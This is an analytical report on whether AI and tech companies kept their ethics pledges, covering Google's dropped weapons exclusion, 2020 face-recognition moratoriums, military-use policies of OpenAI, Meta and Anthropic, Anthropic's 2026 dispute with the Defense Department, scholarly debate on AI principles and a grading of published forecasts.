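| AI whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google will "stay consistent with" these principles |

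The executives did not mention that they were dropping the promises on weapons and surveillance. Fortune (2025) reported that when the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same announcement. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new language was vague enough to allow work on military weapons and surveillance.

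Google deleted its weapons exclusion but kept softened versions of two broader promises. Kelleher's worry about vagueness was reasonable in 2018, but vague wording did not end the pledge. If the exclusion had been vague enough, Google could have reinterpreted it instead of deleting it.

Google's stated reason was competition between countries, which is close to what Work had stressed. Competition between companies probably mattered too, since OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had opened their models to some military or intelligence work in 2024. Demand had also grown. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

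The influence of politics is harder to assess. Google changed the principles two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and the new administration wanted closer ties between technology companies and the military. The timing suggests that politics may have played a part, but Google would have faced the same commercial pressure under another president. The defence commentators therefore named at least two of the likely causes. They deserve only modest credit, though, because they set no deadline for their prediction and were mainly arguing that Google should change course.

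### Face recognition and the police

Three companies restricted sales of face recognition within four days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested commercial systems, including IBM's and Microsoft's, that classify people's gender from photographs of their faces. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but did not exceed 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

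On 8 June IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition software and opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. It set no end date. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition service, Rekognition, and said it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules. It exempted organisations that look for missing and trafficked people. On 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law "grounded in human rights".

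Amazon's promise attracted the most doubt because it covered only a year. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the threat to civil rights would "not disappear in a year" and called for a moratorium until the dangers were dealt with. The campaign group Fight for the Future called the announcement a publicity stunt and suspected that Amazon wanted to help write the law that would regulate it.

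These objections would have been wrong as a forecast that Amazon would soon resume selling face recognition to the police. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. Congress never passed the law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for, and none of the three companies is known to have withdrawn its pledge by late 2026. In 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition.

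The companies kept some room to do business. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics system for the British government that would let police match faces against stored photographs. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system was not general purpose and could not search live video. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to search images for weapons and other items. Amazon's moratorium covered police departments that used the service to compare faces, so the project did not clearly break it. Microsoft's pledge was also about police departments. Days after Microsoft announced it, the ACLU released emails showing that the company had earlier tried to sell face recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration, a federal agency.

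Keeping these pledges cost the companies little money. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer for face recognition, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. Police could buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, which said in 2020 that it would stay in the market. The three companies more or less kept their pledges, but this did not stop police from using the technology, as Axon's trial in Edmonton shows.

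### The military policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

Developers of language models began with broad restrictions on military use. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" applications. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons. It said some national security work, such as protecting software from attack, fitted its mission. By the end of the year, it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

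Meta's licence for its Llama models has prohibited military use since 2023. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model. The episode showed that once the model was public, Meta could enforce its ban against American companies that cared about the licence but not against a foreign army.

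Anthropic wrote separate terms for government customers. By January 2026 its policy for the Defense Department allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that between 2024 and 2026 companies "including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Meta" had gradually reversed earlier bans on military applications and begun to seek defence partnerships. This describes OpenAI and Meta well but is too simple for Google, whose 2018 principles excluded weapons while promising more work with the military. Still, all four now accept military uses they once excluded.

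### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began discussing a new deployment of Anthropic's language model, Claude. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, bases its account of the negotiations mainly on undisputed facts.

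Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave, though this reason could stop applying as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law wasn't enough. That concern would remain until the law changed.

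The department's main argument was that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic's executives had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If so, a military customer would understandably find this unacceptable.

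On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, the department might declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide the access requested. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

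OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. It said the deal also protected against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the two companies appeared to share the same red lines. But OpenAI's contract allowed use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and department policy, so a change in either could alter those limits. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

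Anthropic challenged the government in two courts under different laws and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She pointed out that the day after the formal designation, Michael had written "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely.

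The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had already refused in April to suspend the designation made under the second law. It later upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court ruled on 25 September that Hegseth had acted within his authority, and Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

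While asking the D.C. Circuit for emergency relief, Anthropic estimated that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Defense Department did cancel its contracts with Anthropic, and by September it was about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But some agencies began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model while the dispute continued. Anthropic may also have gained customers and recruits by refusing, so its net loss is unknown.

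This is the strongest case so far of an AI company keeping a limit when a large customer wanted it gone. The ethics boards had left open whether a company would give up something valuable at a late stage. This company did, which partly answers the question, but its executives made the decision without an outside board forcing them to.

It is easier to verify that a contract contains a limit than that the limit is followed. The California court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its terms and cannot see how the department uses Claude. The Future of Life Institute's expert reviewers criticised the company over a reported link between Claude and an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the reported use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had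 made the final decision. Anthropic can therefore keep both promises while its model contributes to deaths that many supporters of such promises hoped to prevent.

### Why some pledges lasted longer

| Pledge | What it ruled out | Position in late 2026 | Time kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June 2018 | Weapons and some surveillance | Dropped in February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
| IBM, June 2020 | General-purpose face recognition | No known withdrawal; sells a narrower system | 6½ years so far |
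| Amazon, June 2020 | Police use of Rekognition to compare faces | Extended indefinitely in 2021; no known withdrawal | 6½ years so far |
| Microsoft, June 2020 | Face recognition for US police departments | No known withdrawal; extended to another service | 6½ years so far |
| OpenAI, before 2024 | All military and warfare uses | Dropped in January 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta, July 2023 | Military use of Llama | Exception for the US government since November 2024 | 16 months without the exception |
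| Anthropic, by 2025 | Autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Kept | More than a year so far |

Amazon's pledge most clearly outlasted expectations. It was due to run for one year and has lasted more than six. Google's pledge also lasted longer than a cynic might have guessed in 2018, when the company had just quickly changed direction under pressure.

The money at stake explains most of the outcomes in the table. Police departments paid very little for face recognition, so three companies could stop selling it to them and lose little revenue. Google made its weapons pledge when its main military AI contract was worth about $15 million, and abandoned it when the market was growing quickly. Anthropic is the exception, because it refused even though it had a great deal to lose.

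Narrow wording also seems to have helped companies keep their pledges. OpenAI's and Meta's restrictions covered nearly everything a military might do, including work that few people would object to, and both companies soon loosened them to allow such work. Anthropic had also given up most of its restrictions before it refused to drop the last two. But a narrow promise is easier to keep partly because it forbids less, as IBM's British contract shows.

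Public attention is a weaker explanation. It helped produce the pledges of 2018 and 2020, and may have made it harder for Anthropic to back down after Amodei's public refusal. Yet Google dropped its best-known promise with the press watching and suffered no obvious commercial harm. Its staff had been the most effective source of pressure in 2018 but had much less influence by 2025. In March 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI filed a court brief defending a company's right to refuse military work, but they filed it on behalf of Anthropic rather than their own employers.

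## What scholars, surveyed experts and market analysts expected of AI principles, 2018 to 2021

Google's weapons pledge was part of a list of principles, most of them much more general. By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI (Mittelstadt, *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, 2019). Jobin, Ienca and Vayena mapped these documents in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and found that they converged on five ideas: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on what the ideas meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice.

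A principle that AI should be fair gives employees much less guidance about what to refuse than a pledge not to build weapons does. Scholars disagreed about whether such a principle would change anything, and some thought it could do harm by persuading governments that they didn't need to pass laws.

### The case against principles

Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to ethics as the easy option, which let companies talk about ethics when they should have been talking about the law. He described a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved but took no responsibility for its data protection scandal, in which the health data of 1.6 million people had been transferred without a legal basis.

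Wagner also thought companies would probably have to violate fundamental rights often, and very publicly, before the European Commission acted. The Commission was preparing ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner objected that these rights were already law, and that restating them as ethics made them look optional.

Mittelstadt's argument was about professions. Medicine also relies on broad ethical principles, but he saw four differences that made them work better there:

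- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers answer mainly to employers and shareholders.
- Medicine has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, including scandals that led to new rules.
- Hospitals have ethics committees and other tested ways of turning principles into decisions.
- Doctors who behave badly can lose their licence. AI developers don't need one.

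He also thought that agreement on a word like "fairness" could hide disagreement. Suppose a court uses software to flag defendants who are likely to be rearrested, and the software assesses 100 people from each of two groups (the numbers are invented).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would be rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| People the software flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who would be rearrested | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
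| Wrongly flagged, among those who would not be rearrested | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The developer can call this fair because a flag means the same thing in both groups, but a defendant can call it unfair because harmless people in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other group. A company that promises only "fairness" hasn't specified which of these meanings it intends.

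Mittelstadt made two checkable claims. He thought stronger legal and professional accountability for AI developers was unlikely "in the near term". He also set a test for his opponents, saying the principles "could be deemed successful" if AI ethics led to a unified legal framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data developers use.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them, and he noted that engineers already had technical fixes for these problems. He asked whether guidelines affected people's decisions and answered, "No, most often not." His main evidence was an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven ethical scenarios. Those who had seen a professional code of ethics answered much like those who hadn't.

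The experiment shows that reading a code probably does little by itself, but it doesn't test a company that backs its principles with a review process, as Microsoft does. Mittelstadt cited a broader analysis of earlier studies, which found that codes did affect behaviour when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This finding seems a better summary of the evidence than Hagendorff's.

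Hagendorff also wrote, wrongly, that none of the guidelines discussed existential threats, and he added that real experts found the idea of a strong AI rather absurd. The Asilomar Principles, which he had included, contain a call for developers to plan for "catastrophic or existential risks". Such risks later became a main subject of companies' safety frameworks.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019) quotes Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, as saying that companies "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" on how their systems affect society. A company that pays for studies and controls the data can steer researchers towards questions it wants answered. Benkler wanted public funding and enough data from companies to hold them accountable. He called government an "indispensable counterweight" in the Berkman Klein Center's *How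 Tech Companies Are Shaping the Rules Governing AI* (2019).

These were recommendations, not forecasts, but the EU has since adopted a measure similar to the one Benkler proposed on data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019) that technology companies were funding "ethical AI" research to promote their position on regulation. He said they supported either no law or a moderate law requiring technical adjustments to a controversial technology, and opposed laws that would restrict or ban its use. Large companies might even prefer a moderate law to none, since they could afford the staff to comply with it.

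Ochigame's evidence came partly from the Partnership on AI. In late 2018 its staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California bill that would replace cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Ochigame and his colleagues thought courts shouldn't use the scores at all, but the draft treated the problem as one of poor data and bias. He acknowledged that none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these tools, which weakens the episode as evidence of self-interest. California voters rejected the bill in 2020.

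His claim about lobbying was easier to test, and it held up well. In March 2020 Washington state passed a face recognition law that Microsoft supported and that a state senator employed by Microsoft had sponsored. The law required human review and let outsiders test the software for bias, but it did not ban police from using it. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's planned AI law while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The moratoriums of June 2020 fit the claim less well, because Amazon, IBM and Microsoft gave up some police business that no national law had forbidden.

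### The case for principles

In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, published in May 2019, the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi partly agreed with the critics. He argued that with more than 70 lists of principles available, companies could pick one that justified what they were already doing. He thought a single authoritative list would make this harder. Floridi was a member of the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines, and he disclosed that Google had funded some of his research.

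He also thought ethics could do things that law couldn't. It could guide lawmakers before they wrote a law, help courts interpret an existing one, and discourage conduct that was legal but unwise, such as leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm. He called the guidelines "just the first step" and expected them to inform EU legislation. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) similarly described them as part of a "continuous journey" towards a system of governance.

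Floridi's and Wagner's views were closer than they seemed, because both recognised that self-governance could be used to delay or avoid necessary laws. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2021) explains that Floridi called this "ethics lobbying". They disagreed about whether the EU's guidelines were an example of it.

Other defenders saw more practical uses for principles. *From What to How* (2019), which Floridi wrote with Jessica Morley and others, argued that people designing AI together needed a common framework, but acknowledged a large gap between principles and practice. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), whose writers included Gebru and Mitchell, proposed that companies audit their own products against their published principles before release. Even a vague principle would give auditors something to measure against until better standards existed.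 Google's later treatment of both women shows how much an internal audit depends on the company's willingness to accept unfavorable findings.

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) criticised companies for using the word "ethics" to avoid regulation, but also criticised the companies' critics, who had begun to treat moral philosophy as if it were nothing more than ethics boards and corporate codes. Bietti argued that if these critics gave up on ethics altogether, they would lose the arguments they needed to explain why a technology was wrong.

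### From the EU's guidelines to its AI Act

The European Commission published its guidelines in April 2019. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that 23 of the 52 experts who drafted them came from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Industry representatives pushed to delete the term, and the final version didn't contain it.

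Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time", in a passage quoted by Haggstrom (2019), who had helped with some of the drafting. Yet Metzinger also called the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", according to the excerpt in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. A year later, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission's legislative plans had ignored its own experts.

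The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EU governments gave it final approval in May 2024, as *Legal and ethical implications of AI-based crowd analysis* recounts. The Act's introduction cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements, many of which became legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes this as a move from soft law to legislation.

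| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest equivalent in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system |
| Robustness and safety | Rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Rules on training data; privacy mostly left to existing law |
| Transparency | Instructions for users, and automatic records |
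| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, but no separate article on fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Duties on providers, with fines |

Floridi was right that the guidelines would inform legislation. He deserves somewhat less credit than an outsider would, because the Commission had appointed his group partly for that purpose. We can also infer little from his success about principles that companies write for themselves, because the guidelines influenced legislation through the Commission's power to propose laws. Google's and Microsoft's principles had no similar route into the Act, although some later laws do build on companies' safety frameworks.

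The EU AI Act later addressed part of Metzinger's complaint about red lines by banning social scoring, which was on his list, along with several other practices. But it exempts military AI, so it does nothing about autonomous weapons, which were also on the list. He also thought "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense because only people can be trustworthy, but the Act uses "trustworthy" and related words more than 20 times, according to *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*.

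It is harder to say whether the ethics debate bought companies time. The EU took about three years to get the AI Act from proposal to adoption, compared with four for its general data protection law. Companies did win a delay later. In July 2025 dozens of European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported. But the companies argued that the rules were unclear and would harm Europe's competitiveness, not that their own ethics codes made the law unnecessary, as critics in 2019 had expected them to argue.

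Wagner's forecast mostly failed. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised AI legislation in July 2019, three months after the guidelines came out, without a wave of publicised violations forcing her to. Wagner's mechanism does explain one later addition, a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, which the EU adopted in 2026 after widespread abuse.

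Mittelstadt's predictions were more accurate. He was right about the near term on any ordinary reading, because the EU's AI Act took five years to arrive and most of its high-risk duties still don't apply. His prediction about professional accountability has held up even longer, since AI developers still don't need a licence. The EU has only partly met his test for success. It has a unified framework, but the Act works mainly like product safety law and doesn't require developers to put users' interests first, as doctors must do for patients.

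The United States still has no general federal law on AI, as the theory of ethics washing would predict. But Congress hasn't passed a general privacy law either, despite decades of debate, so its inaction on AI may have little to do with companies' principles.

### The Pew and Elon University canvass

The largest collection of forecasts from the period came from Pew Research Center and Elon University's Imagining the Internet Center. Between 30 June and 27 July 2020, they asked experts whether, by 2030, "most of the AI systems being used by organizations of all sorts" would "employ ethical principles focused primarily on the public good". Of the 602 respondents, 68% expected that most systems would not and 32% expected that they would.

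Pew Research Center and its partner invited people from a database they had built, drawing on companies, governments, universities, foundations and activist groups. Nobody knows how those who chose to reply differed from experts who weren't invited or didn't answer, so the result has no meaningful margin of error and we can't treat 68% as the view of AI experts in general. The timing may also have affected the answers, since the canvass opened less than three weeks after the last of the face recognition pledges, when many Americans were paying close attention to racial justice.

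The question will be hard to resolve even in 2030. Suppose a bank uses one chatbot whose developer has published principles about the public good, and 30 internal programs that detect fraud, set prices and predict demand without any such principles. About 3% of the bank's AI qualifies if we count systems, but all of it might if we count conversations with customers. The word "employ" is also ambiguous, because a company can publish principles without following them. And most companies' principles are meant to balance the public good against what customers want, so a grader would have to decide whether the public good came first.

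Whether the majority was right is still open. The most generous reading could produce a "yes", but the strictest would almost certainly produce a "no". If the two readings do differ, the majority's answer would count as unclear under the rule for vague forecasts.

The written answers are more useful because some respondents explained how they thought events would unfold. Mike Godwin, a former general counsel of the Wikimedia Foundation, expected governments to adapt slowly and companies to deploy AI before they had privacy safeguards. He thought some public abuse would then trigger "reactive limitations", most likely a patchwork of rules for particular uses. Pew Research Center published his answer more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

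Godwin's forecast has held up well, especially in the United States. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the service was unavailable there for about a month. In May 2025, after a series of cases of teenagers making fake nude pictures of classmates, the United States made it a crime to publish such images without consent. The EU's AI Act doesn't fit his account, because it is a general law that the Commission began planning before these events.

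Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, expected developers to build ethics into AI that deals directly with people, but mostly for clear-cut situations. He was right that they would try. Chatbot developers now train their models to refuse obviously harmful requests, and some go beyond clear-cut cases. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude in its published constitution to weigh conflicting values. Cascio also wrote that "Deepfake AIs will not have built-in restrictions on use." The best-known commercial image generators do block many requests involving real people, but his prediction holds for many open models and for apps designed to undress people in photographs.

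A third common idea, which Pew listed among the main worries, was that competition, especially between the United States and China, would matter more to AI development than ethics. Google gave global competition as a reason when it dropped its exclusion of weapons in 2025. That is only one decision, but it was the clearest test of the best-known set of corporate principles.

### What machine learning researchers thought

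*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The team contacted 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were somewhat more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

The researchers surveyed rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). They gave the Partnership on AI an average of 1.89, just below the European Union at 1.98 and above the United Nations at 1.74. Among the companies, they trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft most. They trusted Facebook least of the American companies.

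These scores measure trust and are not forecasts, so later events can't prove them wrong. A researcher might trust OpenAI more than Facebook and still expect both to break their promises. But Access Now resigned from the Partnership a year later, which makes the Partnership's score look too high.

Fifty-nine percent of the researchers agreed that institutions, including companies, should review the ethical implications of machine learning research before publishing it. This was a view about what ought to happen, and it left open who would do the reviewing. Google's review of Gebru's paper was one form of pre-publication review, but managers used it to hold back criticism of language models rather than to prevent misuse of the models.

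The closest thing to a forecast was a question about what respondents would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. Neither figure has had a fair test. Google's decision to drop its ban on weapons in 2025 led to protests and some departures, but no reported mass resignation. However, that decision did not necessarily mean assigning staff to build weapons, and few of the respondents may have worked at Google. People also tend to say they would resign more readily than they actually do.

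Zhang and colleagues also asked how important it was to manage 13 problems carefully over the next ten years. Researchers gave the risks of competition between the United States and China the lowest rating of the 13, 1.77 out of 3, while the American public gave them 2.52. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the researchers may have taken the risk seriously but doubted that companies and governments could manage it. Google later cited this competition when it rewrote its principles.

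*AI Governance in 2019*, published in Shanghai in 2020, contains 44 short articles by 50 experts from several countries. *Research summary* (Lanteigne, 2020) reported that many of the experts discussed the large number of ethical principles and saw governments slowly moving from principles towards policy. The EU's proposal the following year suggests that they were right about the trend. But they were mostly describing the past year and giving advice. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, called for China and the United States to work together on AI, and the philosopher Colin Allen praised journalists for drawing attention to its problems, but neither was predicting what companies would do.

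### Predictions from market analysts

Market analysts were more willing to date their predictions. Gartner and Forrester sell research and advice to companies that buy technology, so they have a commercial reason to predict changes that clients will want help with. They consistently predicted rapid growth in responsible AI, a common business term for putting ethical principles into practice.

In September 2021 Gartner predicted that by 2023 everyone hired to develop or train AI would have to demonstrate expertise in responsible AI. A single hire without that expertise would have proved the prediction wrong, and it missed by a wide margin. The job site Indeed reported in 2025 that only about 1% of AI-related job advertisements mentioned responsible AI. Employers may test for skills they don't advertise, but that could hardly account for the other 99%.

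An earlier Gartner prediction is much harder to grade. In 2019 the firm said that by 2023, 75% of large organisations would hire specialists in "AI behavior forensic, privacy and customer trust". If this meant hiring experts who investigate how AI systems behave, the prediction almost certainly failed, because few companies ever created such a job. If a privacy specialist was enough, it was already partly true when Gartner made it, because European law had required many large companies to appoint a data protection officer since 2018.

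Forrester predicted in late 2021 that at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. A bias bounty is a cash reward for outsiders who find that an AI system treats people unfairly, modeled on the rewards software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter had run the first well-known one a few months earlier. The winner showed that Twitter's photo-cropping software favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

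Forrester expected five large companies to start their own bias bounties in 2022, but no public record shows that five did. That October a volunteer group ran a competition with money from Microsoft, Amazon and a start-up, a much smaller commitment than a company opening its own products to inspection. Twitter, which had pioneered the bounties, dismissed most of its AI ethics team in November after Elon Musk bought the company. The idea later spread in another form when, in August 2023, eight AI developers let more than 2,000 people at a hacker conference in Las Vegas look for bias and other faults in their language models. Forrester was therefore partly right about the direction, but wrong about the date and about how much companies would do on their own.

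Wagner expected governments to wait for a scandal, but the EU acted sooner. Gartner and Forrester made the opposite error, expecting companies to act voluntarily within a year or two, when most did not. Both firms knew their clients well, but they seem to have relied too much on those clients' stated plans, or on what the firms hoped to sell them.

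## Forecasts with deadlines and probabilities, 2018 to 2021

Gartner and Forrester put dates on their predictions but no probabilities. It is easier to score the State of AI Report's yearly predictions, which each had a twelve-month deadline, and the probabilities that volunteers gave on forecasting platforms. But only a few of these forecasts were about how AI companies would govern themselves, and some of those were never resolved.

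### A laboratory that "goes dark"

In June 2018, technology investors Benaich and Hogarth (2018) made eight predictions for the coming year in *State of AI*. The last was that a major research institution would go dark by "refraining from publishing key work in the open due to geopolitical concerns". They later graded it a hit. The scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* gives as evidence that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had made its research "non-disclosed by default".

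MIRI is a small nonprofit in California that studies how to keep very advanced AI under control. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to publish them. It worried about helping others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It still published some work. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes "Embedded Agency", a long public account of why it is hard to define good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

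| What the forecast required | MIRI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A major research institution | Well known in AI safety, but small | Yes |
| Key work kept private | New results by default; other work still public | The full GPT-2 model, for nearly nine months |
| Geopolitical concerns as the reason | No, fear of speeding up dangerous AI | No, fear of fake news, impersonation and spam |

OpenAI's later release of GPT-2 shouldn't count against the grade, because the full model was still private when the year ended. MIRI's nonprofit status doesn't affect the grade either, since the forecast was about a "research institution", but it does make MIRI's decision weak evidence about AI companies. The main problem is that the forecast included a motive, rivalry between countries, and neither organisation withheld its work for that reason.

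Under the State of AI Report's own rules, a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition is a "partial", which would have been a fairer grade. The forecast looks better over a longer period because the leading American companies later withheld far more, though mainly for commercial reasons.

### A change of governance and the one-year clock

The 2019 *State of AI Report* predicted that AI governance would become a bigger topic and that at least one major AI company would make "a substantial change to their governance model". The October 2020 edition (Hogarth and Benaich, 2020) wrote "Nope, business as usual" and graded the prediction a miss.

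That was about right, although one case is arguable. In May 2020 Facebook, which had one of the largest AI laboratories, named the first members of its Oversight Board, but that board rules on users' posts, not on AI research or products.

The clear cases fell outside the forecast period. OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, three months before the forecast was published. The next clear case came in 2023, when Anthropic announced a trust with the power to elect some of the company's directors. OpenAI restructured again in 2025.

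That makes about three substantial changes in the nine years from 2018 to 2026, or one every three years. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/3}$. This gives 28% for one year, 34% for the fifteen months that passed before the grading, and 81% for five years. Someone who correctly believed that AI companies would keep changing their governance would still have lost most one-year bets on it. With a five-year deadline, the 2019 forecast would have come true.

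The authors defend the short deadline by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". That is a fair point, but the right length depends on how often the event happens. A year is suitable for forecasting benchmark results that researchers improve every few months, but a company's constitution may change twice in a decade, so whether a one-year forecast about it is correct depends mostly on luck.

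### The State of AI Report's record

The editions from 2018 to 2021 contain 30 graded predictions. The authors counted 16 hits, 3 partials and 11 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 58% if each partial counts as half a hit.

| Topic | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Industry | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardware | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Geopolitics | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
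| Biology | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Talent, investment and software tools (one each) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 30 | 16 | 3 | 11 |

The two "safety" predictions are the ones about going dark and governance, so the whole record on self-governance is one hit and one miss, or one partial and one miss if the first gets the fairer grade. Two cases are too few to estimate a forecaster's skill. Even the full set of 30 predictions is small. If we treat it as a random sample, 16 hits would be unsurprising from a forecaster whose long-run hit rate was anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

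The authors did best on research and industry, with 10 hits out of 15. On hardware, geopolitics and investment they had 2 hits out of 8, one of which was a prediction that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Most of the failed predictions in this group required a buyer and seller to agree on a deal, or a government to step in, within twelve months. A change in a company's governance is more like these events than like a research result, because it depends on a few people reaching an agreement in private. The high score for industry is a poor guide to predictions about governance, because those five industry predictions were about start-up funding, self-driving mileage, privacy software, a new company and the closure of a laboratory.

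Self-grading is a further reason for caution. The authors publish the evidence for every verdict, which lets anyone check them, and they advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". Some of the hits deserve suspicion too:

- In 2021 they predicted that a small hybrid model would match the best image recognition score with a tenth of the parameters. The model they cited scored 89.53% against 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters.
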